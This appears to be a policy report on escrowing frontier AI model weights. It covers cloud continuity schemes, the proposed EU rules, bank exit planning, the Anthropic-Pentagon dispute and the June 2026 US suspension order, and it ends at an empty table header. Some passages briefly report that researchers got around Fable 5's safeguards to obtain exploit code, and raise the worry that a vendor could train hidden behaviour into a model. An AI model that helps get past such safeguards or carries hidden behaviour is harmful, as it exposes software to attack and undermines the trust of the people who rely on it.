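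### Microsoft's code in Switzerland

Cloud services are much harder to hand over than registries, because each large provider has built its own software and changes it constantly. Still, in April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments something close to escrow with a standby operator. It would store backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give European partners the legal rights to use the code if a court required Microsoft to suspend its services.

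Microsoft had two possible partners. Bleu, a joint venture of the French companies Capgemini and Orange, offers Microsoft's cloud services under French control. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, was building a similar service for Germany's public sector. Microsoft said it was already enabling both to keep their own data centres running, and that it would pursue arrangements for its ordinary European data centres.

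Microsoft also promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its European cloud. The code becomes available to the partners when a court requires a suspension, so they might have no right to it if Microsoft obeyed a government order while its challenge was still being heard. During that period, customers would have a service only if a judge put the order on hold.

The announcement leaves out much of what an escrow agreement would normally contain. It doesn't name a neutral agent, say how often Microsoft would update the copies, or provide for anyone to test whether a partner could build a working cloud from them. It also doesn't explain who would control Microsoft's data centres after a suspension. The partners might need those data centres, because European companies held only about 15 percent of Europe's cloud market in 2022 and would struggle to find enough spare machines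 elsewhere.

A year later, in April 2026, *One year on*, by Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, reported that Microsoft's promise to contest suspension orders was now legally binding in contracts with national governments and the European Commission. Microsoft had also launched a "resiliency partnership" with Delos Cloud to keep services running in a crisis. The report doesn't mention the code in Switzerland. Microsoft may have stored it there without announcing it, but customers have no public evidence that the copies exist or are up to date.

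### Amazon's copy for its own staff

Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate set of data centres, in Germany in January 2026. Amazon designed it to keep running if it lost contact with the rest of AWS. Authorised staff who live in the EU have independent access to a replica of the source code they need to maintain the services.

This solves a problem that Microsoft's plan leaves open, because the people with access to the code already run the service and wouldn't have to learn it in an emergency. But the arrangement isn't escrow, since no outside agent holds the code and no customer has a right to it. The staff work for a company that Amazon owns, and if Amazon told them to stop, customers would have no claim to the replica.

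The European Commission objects to this whole class of product in the introduction to its proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Without naming any company, it says that providers have launched special versions of their services in response to European worries, but that these don't solve the main problem, because the providers are still subject to foreign law and the services could still be degraded or disrupted. How much force an American sanctions or export order would have over such a service is a separate legal question. The Commission's criticism applies more strongly to Amazon's scheme than to Microsoft's, which would at least place the code with companies that Microsoft doesn't own.

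### The proposed EU law

The Commission's proposal, published on 3 June 2026, would sort cloud services for the public sector into four levels of assurance. Almost every provider selling to public bodies would have to meet level 1, and governments would decide which of their more sensitive activities need level 2, 3 or 4.

None of the four levels requires escrow. The proposal relies instead on control over the provider and on plans for replacing software:

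- At level 2, a provider under foreign control must show that it has prevented its parent company or a foreign government from disrupting the service. For software owned by foreign companies, it needs a documented plan for migrating to something else if the vendor fails or a foreign government imposes restrictions. Auditors must be able to inspect the source code of security-related components.
- At level 3, the provider generally can't be under foreign control at all. The Commission may make exceptions for approved countries, but not for one whose laws could force a provider to disrupt its service.
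- At level 4, there are no exceptions for approved countries, and nobody outside the EU may have effective control over how the software is developed and maintained.

The level 4 rule comes closest to addressing the weakness of a stored copy of code, which is that someone must keep repairing it. The proposal defines effective control to include influence over security repairs and the software's long-term future. A partner that received Microsoft's code from Switzerland would control its copy from that day but would need enough programmers to maintain it.

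Under the level 3 exception in the EU proposal, a foreign-controlled provider "should allow for reasonable access to the code". The proposal doesn't specify who gets access or whether they may keep a copy. In the FilmFlex case, "access" included a copy, but FilmFlex had a licence to modify the software. The EU proposal gives public bodies no such licence.

The migration plans are more demanding. Under the list of evidence for auditors, providers have to identify alternative software, test it and plan the switch. If nothing equivalent exists, they must find a way to keep a minimum service going. A cloud service built on an American frontier model would probably need a weaker model ready, such as an open-weight one. The criteria don't cover hardware, so even a level 4 service could depend on American chips.

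The proposal isn't law, and its final form may differ a good deal. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, expects the assurance levels to be one of the main points of contention between the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

### What bank supervisors require

Banks have had to plan for losing a supplier for longer than most public bodies have. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires them to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. The Act doesn't prescribe escrow, but a bank must identify alternatives, write a plan for moving to one, and test the plan sufficiently. Its contract must also require the supplier to keep serving it during a transition period.

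In a 2021 supervisory statement on outsourcing, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority distinguishes a planned exit from a "stressed" one, which follows a supplier's failure or a serious disruption. It expects banks to consider temporary measures for a stressed exit, such as escrow arrangements that let them keep using a technology. The regulator thus treats escrow as a way to gain time, not as a replacement for the supplier.

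These rules put the duty on the customer, who can't always get the vendor to agree. A transition period helps only if the supplier is able and willing to continue. For a bank that uses a frontier model, the cheapest exit plan is usually to have a second developer's model tested and ready. A supervisor would probably accept that more readily than a right to weights the bank couldn't run. This plan would fail if the same event cut off both developers.

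### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | What is held | Who would operate the service | What triggers it | Tested? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICANN's registries | Daily copies of registration data, with an escrow agent | Nominet, CIRA or CNNIC | Downtime above a weekly limit or failed deposits, at ICANN's discretion | Yes, in yearly exercises and seven small takeovers |
| Microsoft | Promised copies of its code in Switzerland | European partners | A court requiring Microsoft to suspend services | No published test |
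| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | A replica of the source code, inside the company | Amazon's own EU-resident staff | Loss of contact with the rest of AWS | No reported use in an emergency |
| Proposed EU law | No required deposit | The provider, using replacement software | A software vendor's failure or foreign restrictions | Providers would have to test their alternatives |
| Bank supervision in the EU and Britain | No required deposit, though British guidance suggests escrow | A new supplier or the bank itself | A supplier's failure, disruption or a planned exit | Banks must test their own plans |

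ICANN's scheme is the only one in the table that combines a current deposit, an outside operator with proven skills and a trigger that the failing company can't block. ICANN could impose all three because a registry can't do business without an ICANN contract. A government has that kind of power over a frontier developer only if the developer badly needs its market, and Diebold's departure from North Carolina suggests that some vendors would rather leave a market than comply.

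A government that got such terms would still have to find an operator equivalent to Nominet. The obvious candidates are the large cloud companies that already host frontier models, because they have the chips and some experience of serving the models. But most are American and couldn't shield their customers from the June 2026 cut-off. A European operator might be beyond the reach of an American order, but it would need to rent or buy the hardware and practise with the model before any crisis. The developer would have to allow that practice even if it feared for its weights.

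## Proposals to escrow model weights and arrangements that resemble them

Nobody appears to have published a detailed scheme for putting a frontier model's weights in escrow. Commercial agents sell a product they call AI escrow, and several writers want governments to control the AI they depend on, but none of them has worked out which files a frontier developer would deposit, who would hold them and under what conditions they would be released. The closest examples are copies of weights that developers have installed on other organisations' machines, for reasons that had little to do with escrow.

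### What agents sell as AI escrow

Commercial AI escrow is for businesses that have built on an AI model. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* lists four kinds of material to deposit: models, their hosting settings, prompts and AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks), and the workflows that connect these to other software. The usual release conditions apply, such as bankruptcy and lack of support. Codekeeper also suggests conditions suited to AI, including a price rise above an agreed threshold, a lasting drop in the model's performance, and the retirement of a model without enough notice to switch.

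Codekeeper's *AI escrow* makes the deposit sound more complete than it is. It shows an example in which the agent holds all five layers of a system, including the models, and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Gemini among the platforms for the model layer. Further down, in the FAQ, the company explains that customers can't deposit the weights of models they access through a provider.

Suppose an insurer reviews claims with an assistant that runs on a closed model. The escrow deposit could contain the assistant's instructions, the links to the claims database and the rules for passing difficult cases to a person. If the developer withdrew the model, the insurer would get these back and could connect them to a different model, which might save months of work. But the new model could judge some claims differently, so the insurer would have to test the whole system again.

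Codekeeper also accepts fine-tuned models that the customer owns, but the value of such a deposit depends on the base model. Many companies fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a layer whose weights form a grid, W, of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the method trains two thin grids, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows, and the computer uses W + BA in place of W. The layer has 16.8 million weights, while B and A together have 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many.

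A customer who received only the low-rank adapter produced by fine-tuning couldn't run anything without the base model's weights. If the base model is open-weight, the customer can download those weights or have them included in the deposit. If it is closed, the developer keeps the weights and usually the adapter too, because it does the fine-tuning on its own servers. AI escrow therefore works best when a vendor has adapted an open-weight model and the customer has never had a copy of the result.

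Codekeeper charges from $599 a month plus a $499 setup fee, or at least $7,687 in the first year. A more expensive plan, from $1,019 a month, includes up to four test rebuilds a year on supported technology. That fee would not cover four tests of a frontier model. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour each, the 64 accelerators that Kimi K3 needs would cost about $4,600 a day, so four one-day tests would cost about $18,400, more than the plan's annual fee.

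Codekeeper will also keep paying for a system's hosting for an agreed period after its provider stops, for $1,799 a month or more. The prepaid guarantee for the Dutch screening system would do much the same. Neither arrangement would help if the model's developer refused to serve the customer.

Escrowsure, a South African escrow agent, makes a similar case in ITWeb's *Is escrow necessary or relevant to AI?* (2026). Guy Krige, its legal counsel, argues that organisations should aim for "minimum viable sovereignty", meaning enough control to keep operating if a supplier fails. He accepts that experimental tools don't need escrow but thinks an underwriting system or a medical workflow might. He also argues that delay causes most continuity failures, and that escrow settles the legal questions before the crisis. Escrow does settle some of those questions, but under the contracts from Louisiana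 and Escrow London, a customer could still wait four or five weeks for an undisputed release. Krige notes that many organisations could survive only hours without a critical system.

A frontier developer could sign an agreement like Codekeeper's and deposit its base model. Neither Codekeeper nor Escrowsure names one that has.

### Continuity for a government

American calls for more government control over AI followed the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. Chuck Flint, who runs the advocacy group Coalition for Affordability and Prosperity, argued in the Washington Examiner (*Anthropic dispute proves sovereign AI is next economic battleground*, 2026) that federal agencies should have to show that they, not the vendor, hold the "operational keys" to their AI systems. The phrase could mean administrator passwords, control of the servers or a copy of the weights. Flint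 didn't propose an escrow agent or release conditions, so his article is at most a passing call for something like escrow.

Congress has concentrated on contract rights. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 required the intelligence agencies' chief information officer to write template contract terms on technical data rights, the government's rights to use and share a vendor's technical information. An agency could try to use such a term to obtain weights and permission to run them. But agencies don't have to adopt the terms, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions* still describes them as a hedge against dependence on technology companies, because an agency with stronger rights can more easily leave a vendor that performs badly.

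Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for certain requirements relating to cloud, data infrastructure* summarises a separate proposal for large Defense Department suppliers, including AI developers with contracts worth at least $50 million in any of the previous five fiscal years. The proposal would direct the department to prioritise the government's role in intellectual property. It would also give the government exclusive rights to access and use its own data, but those rights would not cover the vendor's model weights.

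The drafts of the 2027 defence bill don't appear to go further. Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May 2026, aims to get new AI systems onto the department's platforms within 30 days of their public release. The department would also keep a registry of each system's versions, performance and security status. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes other provisions in the House and Senate drafts on autonomous weapons, incident reporting, AI agents and competition between vendors, but mentions no escrow of weights.

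In the House text, the committee requests a report by 1 March 2027 on how easily the department could move its AI workloads from one cloud to another without significant re-engineering. The report must give the time, cost and technical effort involved, using the department's GenAI.mil platform as one of two case studies, and describe barriers such as licences and proprietary services. It would be useful to anyone planning an escrow, because a government that received a model from escrow would face the same barriers.

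A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave national security agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from more than one company, according to Basumallik and colleagues. It also told the agencies to preserve operational control over their mission systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. As in a bank's exit plan, a second vendor is probably cheaper than escrow, but it does not help if every suitable vendor objects to the same use.

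In October 2025, OpenAI had made a more ambitious proposal. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, it recommended that the US government have infrastructure for running frontier AI "outside of hyperscaler constraints", meaning without the limits that come with the largest cloud companies. On the paper's reading, agencies could then fine-tune a model on classified data and use it without a commercial vendor's involvement. The government would already have the weights, so it wouldn't need them released from escrow, but it would still depend on OpenAI for the next model.

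### Assured access for allied states

A second American vendor is less help to an allied government, because Washington could restrict both vendors at once. At the G7 summit in June 2026, representatives of several member countries raised a "trusted partners" scheme with the US commerce secretary, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The scheme would let allied countries or companies use the most advanced American models. Anthropic had blocked foreign nationals from two of its models days before the summit. Access under the scheme would presumably last only as long as Washington approved of the partner.

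Woodward and Rogoyski want firmer promises, like those countries negotiate for energy or weapons supplies. Under their proposal, the United States would publish its criteria for restricting models, consult allies in advance, exempt them where possible and offer remedies if it cut them off. They also want export deals to include enforceable continuity guarantees and "fallback purchase rights". That phrase could mean a right to buy the weights when a service ended, which would be very close to escrow, but it could equally mean a right to buy chips or computing time.

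Their plan for domestic computing centres also allows for closed weights. They estimate that a state could serve "open-weight or licensed models" to its government and critical industries for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that licensed a closed model for such a centre would have to install the weights there, so the state would have a working copy before any cut-off.

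Escrow would address only some of importing countries' concerns. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* separates three risks: vendors may raise prices, ration scarce computing power, or cut a country off entirely. A deposit might give a customer some leverage over prices. In a shortage, it would help only a country with spare chips of its own. To prepare for a cut-off, Leicht recommends high-security data centres for national security work, backed by contracts with developers, and a weaker developer in a dependable allied country as a fallback, which for European states could be Mistral in France.

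Leicht also warns that a country can't stockpile AI capability. Unlike an oil reserve, which holds the fuel itself, stored weights need machines and electricity to produce each answer. American companies are eager to sell the machines, and Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes the "AI sovereignty" packages they market to governments. It calls the chipmaker Nvidia a main promoter and beneficiary of AI sovereignty. A country that bought such a package would still depend on the United States for chips.

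Developers might be more willing to place weights abroad if special hardware guarded them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that such hardware could also support international agreements by letting states verify commitments about where a model runs and who can use it. The paper doesn't propose that an outside agent hold a copy of the weights for an ally.

An ally may not need closed weights if the free ones are good enough. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with the leading closed models, switching off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Woodward and Rogoyski report two of the results. On 41 tasks based on recent flaws in a web browser's engine, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on about 20. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company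 network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

An escrowed frontier model could therefore have been much more useful for cyber defence that summer than a free open-weight one. But Woodward and Rogoyski think much defensive work, such as sorting logs and deciding which flaws to fix first, doesn't need a frontier model. A state that mainly wanted a model for such work could back up an open-weight one without negotiating for escrow.

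### Preservation of retired models

Other proposals aim to preserve old models whether or not a customer depends on them. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included that some users are attached to particular models, that old models are useful to researchers, and that models might have interests of their own.

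Storing the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost $56 a month, or $672 a year, at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Even several copies would cost very little compared with training.

Anthropic holds the weights itself, and the commitment gives no outsider a right to them. It also lapses when the company ceases to exist, which is when the beneficiary of an ordinary escrow would expect a release. A trustee in bankruptcy might keep the weights to sell them but would have no obvious duty to keep them for former users. While Anthropic is in business, the commitment at least means it could bring back a retired version for a customer who needed one. Developers could also publish regular cryptographic proofs that they still hold the files, though this wouldn't give anyone else a copy.

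The table compares the proposals for each purpose.

| Purpose | Who proposes it | What the holder would keep | Who would hold it | What would release it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuity for businesses | Codekeeper and Escrowsure | Prompts, workflows, settings and models the depositor has the right to deposit | A commercial agent | Insolvency, lack of support, breach or other agreed events |
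| Continuity for a government | Flint | "Operational keys", undefined | The agency using the system | Nothing, since the agency would hold them from the start |
| Continuity for a government | OpenAI | Infrastructure for running frontier models | The US government | Nothing, since the government would already be running the models |
| Assured access for allies | Woodward and Rogoyski | Open-weight or licensed models, alongside negotiated guarantees | The allied state | Nothing for the stored weights; undefined for the purchase rights |
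| Assured access for allies | Leicht | Models in high-security data centres, under contract | The allied state, with developers | Left to the contracts |
| Preservation | Anthropic | Weights of its released models | Anthropic | Nothing |

### Copies already on other organisations' machines

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, with locked metal briefcases and an armed escort. The briefcases contained the weights of o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, according to *The classified frontier* (2026). The laboratory was going to run the model on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. Somebody had to carry the weights in because the network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks.

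If OpenAI stopped operating, Venado could probably keep running o3. The laboratory would have the weights, machine and software already working together, and OpenAI couldn't switch the model off over the internet. An ordinary escrow doesn't give a beneficiary this much on the first day. Whether the laboratory could lawfully keep using the model after its contract ended would depend on the licence. The model would also stay unchanged, because any new version would have to be delivered the same way as the old one.

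Cloud companies have installed models on air-gapped government systems too. In 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies. Google sells a version of its cloud that can run its Gemini models inside a customer's building without an internet connection. Such a system would keep working if outside connections failed or the vendor's public service became unavailable.

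The customer may have less control than the word "air-gapped" implies. If the cloud company's staff run the machines, the agency may never handle the weights directly and may not know how to restart the model after a serious fault. If the intelligence agencies lost OpenAI, Microsoft could still operate GPT-4 for them, but losing Microsoft would be much worse. The House Armed Services Committee wants the Defense Department to prepare, by 31 March 2027, a strategy for AI that works without a steady network connection, and to consider how automation could reduce the need for on-site support staff.

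Microsoft probably has the strongest protection against the loss of a frontier developer. Under terms announced in October 2025, it has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end earlier, in 2030 or when an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), whichever comes first. This earlier limit does not apply to model weights, architecture, or the code for inference and fine-tuning.

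These rights apply while OpenAI is healthy, so Microsoft doesn't have to prove that a release condition has been met or wait for an escrow agent to act. Microsoft also serves OpenAI's models to its own customers every day. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company had the rights and the ability to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. He was trying to reassure customers, but the claim was plausible because Microsoft had the chips, the software and people who knew how to run the models. Those resources make it more like one of ICANN's standby operators than any escrow agent would be.

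The protection belongs to Microsoft, though, not to its cloud customers. Microsoft also got its rights as a major investor that had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and few governments could offer a developer as much in return.

### What a full deposit would contain

Escrowsure's list for an AI application includes model files, prompts, build instructions, and runbooks, which are step-by-step guides to operating a service. A frontier model would need a longer list, because its developer runs it with custom software across many chips. To reproduce the service, a beneficiary would need the following:

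- The weights of the exact version in use, in the numerical format that the developer serves. The deposit should include any smaller models that work alongside the main one, such as a model that sends easy questions to cheaper hardware.
- The tokenizer, a complete description of the architecture, and the hidden markers that separate the user's text from the developer's instructions. A model can load correctly and still give poor answers if these markers are wrong.
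- The serving stack, with its source code, a ready-to-run copy and the exact versions of the compilers and drivers. Developers often write parts of this software for one kind of chip.
- A hardware specification that gives the type and number of chips, their memory, the network between them and the power they draw, along with the number of users this equipment can serve.
- The standing instructions that the developer gives the model, the settings that control how it picks words, and any connected tools, such as web search or a protected space for running code.
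- The safeguards, including the weights of the classifiers, the scores at which they block a request and the rules for human reviewers.
- A set of test questions with the developer's own results. Different chips can produce slightly different arithmetic, so the agent should compare scores and probabilities within an agreed margin instead of expecting identical text.
- The code for fine-tuning, and examples of the data in the right format, so that the beneficiary can adapt the model or correct some of its faults.
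- The training program, the training data and saved copies of the model from earlier in its training. A beneficiary could run the model without these but couldn't properly continue its development. A developer would probably refuse to deposit them, and it may not have the right to pass on all of the data.
- Runbooks, records of past failures and the names of the engineers who know the system.
- Every password and decryption key that the other items require.
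- A licence already in force to copy, run and fine-tune the model after a release and to hire an outside operator, with any export approval that the beneficiary needs.

The developer would have to update these items on different schedules. The weights of a released version don't change, so one deposit for each version is enough. The safeguards, standing instructions and serving software may change every week. A deposit could therefore contain the newest weights but months-old versions of the other items, and checking only the weights wouldn't reveal this.

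## Vendor refusals and government orders to cut off access

Even a complete deposit helps only if the event that ends the beneficiary's access also triggers the deposit's release, and if the beneficiary may then lawfully run what it receives. Two disputes in 2026, neither involving insolvency, test both conditions. In one, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for certain purposes, and the government responded by banning the company's products. In the other, the government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to its newest models.

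### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used versions built for national security work. Anthropic's terms for these versions allowed some uses that its commercial terms didn't, including offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

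In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, and the department asked to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

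The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and two days later the Defense Department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

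The agencies lost Claude because the president told them to stop using it, and an agency under that order couldn't have used a deposited copy either. Anthropic's refusal didn't cut anyone off, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

### What the courts decided

Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, argued for the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a black box controlled by a hostile company.

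Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had invoked two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and that the company didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. She also thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said they were "very close".

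The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel let the department keep Claude out of its supply chain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's view that Claude's continued use was a security risk. In April, the court had declined to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges didn't want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war.

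On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether the vendor's influence is itself a risk

Anthropic gave the California court detailed evidence that it can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the model is on the department's systems, or see what users ask it. The government didn't rebut this evidence. The model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the cloud providers and the department test before anyone uses it. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in the contract, so the company couldn't enforce them by technical means.

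So the department already had most of what weight escrow is meant to provide, which is a working copy that the vendor can't switch off. But it lacked permission to use that copy as it wished, and a copy from an escrow agent wouldn't have given it that permission.

These findings do not refute all of the government's argument. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department in the Washington case, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander may reasonably worry that the company will object to the next operation or withhold the next model. An analysis in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, found serious legal problems with the designation but accepted that Claude raised some worrying questions about vendor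 reliability from the government's perspective.

Escrow would remove only a small part of that worry. The vendor couldn't tamper with a version that the department had tested and an escrow agent held. But if the vendor had trained hidden behaviour into the model, the deposited weights would contain it too. The department conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Escrow also wouldn't give the department any claim to models that Anthropic hadn't yet trained.

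### A release condition for disagreements over use

SourceFile's release condition, the broadest described earlier, covered a vendor's "inability or unwillingness" to meet its obligations. It wouldn't have applied here, because Anthropic was meeting its obligations and had only declined new ones.

To address this kind of dispute, a government could ask for a condition requiring the agent to release the weights if the vendor refuses to permit a lawful use. The two sides would first have to agree on who decides what is lawful. The government would want its own lawyers to decide, while the vendor would want a court, which might take months to rule.

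The licence is a bigger obstacle, because under the Louisiana form a release lets the customer do only what the main contract already allowed. The condition would achieve nothing unless the developer licensed in advance the uses it objects to, and a developer willing to do that could agree to all lawful uses instead. Anthropic would surely have refused, since it told the court that dropping its restrictions would erode the purpose for which its founders created the company.

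A narrower condition has a better chance of being accepted. If the developer suspended or ended the service during a dispute over use, the government could continue its existing, permitted uses for 180 days while it found a replacement. Both sides wanted something similar in 2026, when Amodei offered to help with the move to a replacement and Hegseth demanded up to six more months of service.

The agent would have to release the weights on demand, however, because a contested release under the Louisiana form takes about 125 days, more than two-thirds of the transition period. If the model already ran on the government's machines, a transition clause in the main contract would achieve the same thing without an agent. Escrow would help only if the vendor or a cloud host ran the model.

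### What government contracts provide now

American procurement rules already prevent some vendors from stopping work during a dispute. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes a standard clause that requires a contractor to keep working until the claim is resolved. Google may have been under this duty when more than 3,000 of its employees asked it to cancel Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to identify objects in drone footage. Google declined but later chose not to seek follow-on work, which gave the Pentagon time to look for another vendor.

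The clause requires the vendor only to perform the contract as written, including any limits on use. The department also buys technology through more flexible agreements that can leave the clause out.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, published draft terms for AI contracts. According to Subject to Inquiry, a law-firm blog, the vendor would grant an irrevocable licence to use its AI system for any lawful government purpose. The system could not refuse a request because of the vendor's own discretionary policies, but the vendor wouldn't have to retrain the model or change its weights.

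A developer that signed these terms would have given up the two restrictions Anthropic insisted on. But the "irrevocable" licence lasts only as long as the contract, and the vendor keeps the base model without giving the government a copy.

The draft gives the government ownership of any custom version made for it, and the vendor must delete that version from its systems when the contract ends. An agency that had taken a copy of a fine-tuned adapter would own only a small set of changes to a base model it could no longer run. The draft lets an agency and a vendor renegotiate the intellectual property terms for a particular order, and an agency could use this to add a deposit of the base model and a licence that outlasts the contract.

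The draft also requires the vendor to give 30 days' notice before making a material change to the model or its safeguards. This would give an agency some warning of an unwelcome update, but would not let it stop a vendor from leaving.

The Defense Department has a more ambitious policy on paper. In August 2025 it published guidance on intellectual property in AI programmes, which Trope examines at length. One aim of the guidance is to keep systems running without depending on the contractor, and it mentions retraining nine times in fifteen pages. Under the guidance, programme officials who intend to retrain a model or move it to another platform should plan how to secure rights to the training data, the weights and the documentation.

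This policy grew out of earlier problems with weapons. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the Air Force wanted to maintain its C-17 transport aircraft at its own depots but lacked the technical data rights, and that some suppliers had declined to hand over the data. GAO advised the department to secure such rights early in a purchase, when it has the most bargaining power.

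If the department obtained weights and the right to retrain them at the start, it would be better off than any escrow beneficiary, because it would have months or years to learn how to use them. Trope criticizes the guidance for not settling who would retrain the model or who would control what it is retrained for. A developer that had agreed to aerial reconnaissance might find that the department had adapted its model to choose targets. Trope expects many developers not to bid if the department demands complete discretion, and guidance for contracting officers places no obligations on companies that don't bid.

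### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. If such an order held up in court, it would be more useful to the government than any escrow deposit. It would not depend on a promise made before the crisis, as escrow does, and the developer would have to do the work itself, with its engineers, servers and serving stack still in place, rather than hand over files.

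It is uncertain whether an order under the Act would survive a court challenge. According to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the threat against Anthropic in favour of the supply-chain designation, so no court had to decide whether the Act can require a developer to lift a restriction on use. An order to retrain a model would raise harder questions. Engineers could also resign, and an unwilling company might do no more than the order required.

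The Act doesn't help other governments. Germany couldn't use it against Anthropic, and an American order could give the US military priority over German customers for computing power. The United States therefore needs escrow less than its allies do.

The Act might also discourage developers from agreeing to escrow. An American agent holding a frontier model's weights would be one more company that the government could try to compel, and the agent would have much less reason than the developer to fight such an order.

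### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. A US official later confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said its other models would stay available.

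The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

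According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

Those affected included governments that had just obtained access. In early June the EU had negotiated the use of Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Within a week of the order, more than 100 American and allied security experts had signed an open letter asking Washington to withdraw it.

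### What a deposit would have achieved in June

If a European government had been the beneficiary of an escrow agreement for Mythos 5 with export-control terms like those in the Louisiana form, an American escrow agent would almost certainly have withheld the weights. The order covered all access by foreign nationals, and possessing the weights gives much fuller access than connecting to Anthropic's servers. The US government never published the order, so it isn't certain that its terms would have bound an escrow agent, but the Commerce Department could have sent the agent a separate letter.

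The agreement would also have worked too slowly. The table compares the actual events with the deadlines in the contracts described earlier, assuming that the developer had 30 days from launch to make its first deposit, as under NCC's standard terms, and that nobody objected to the release.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the escrow agreement would have required |
| --- | --- | --- |
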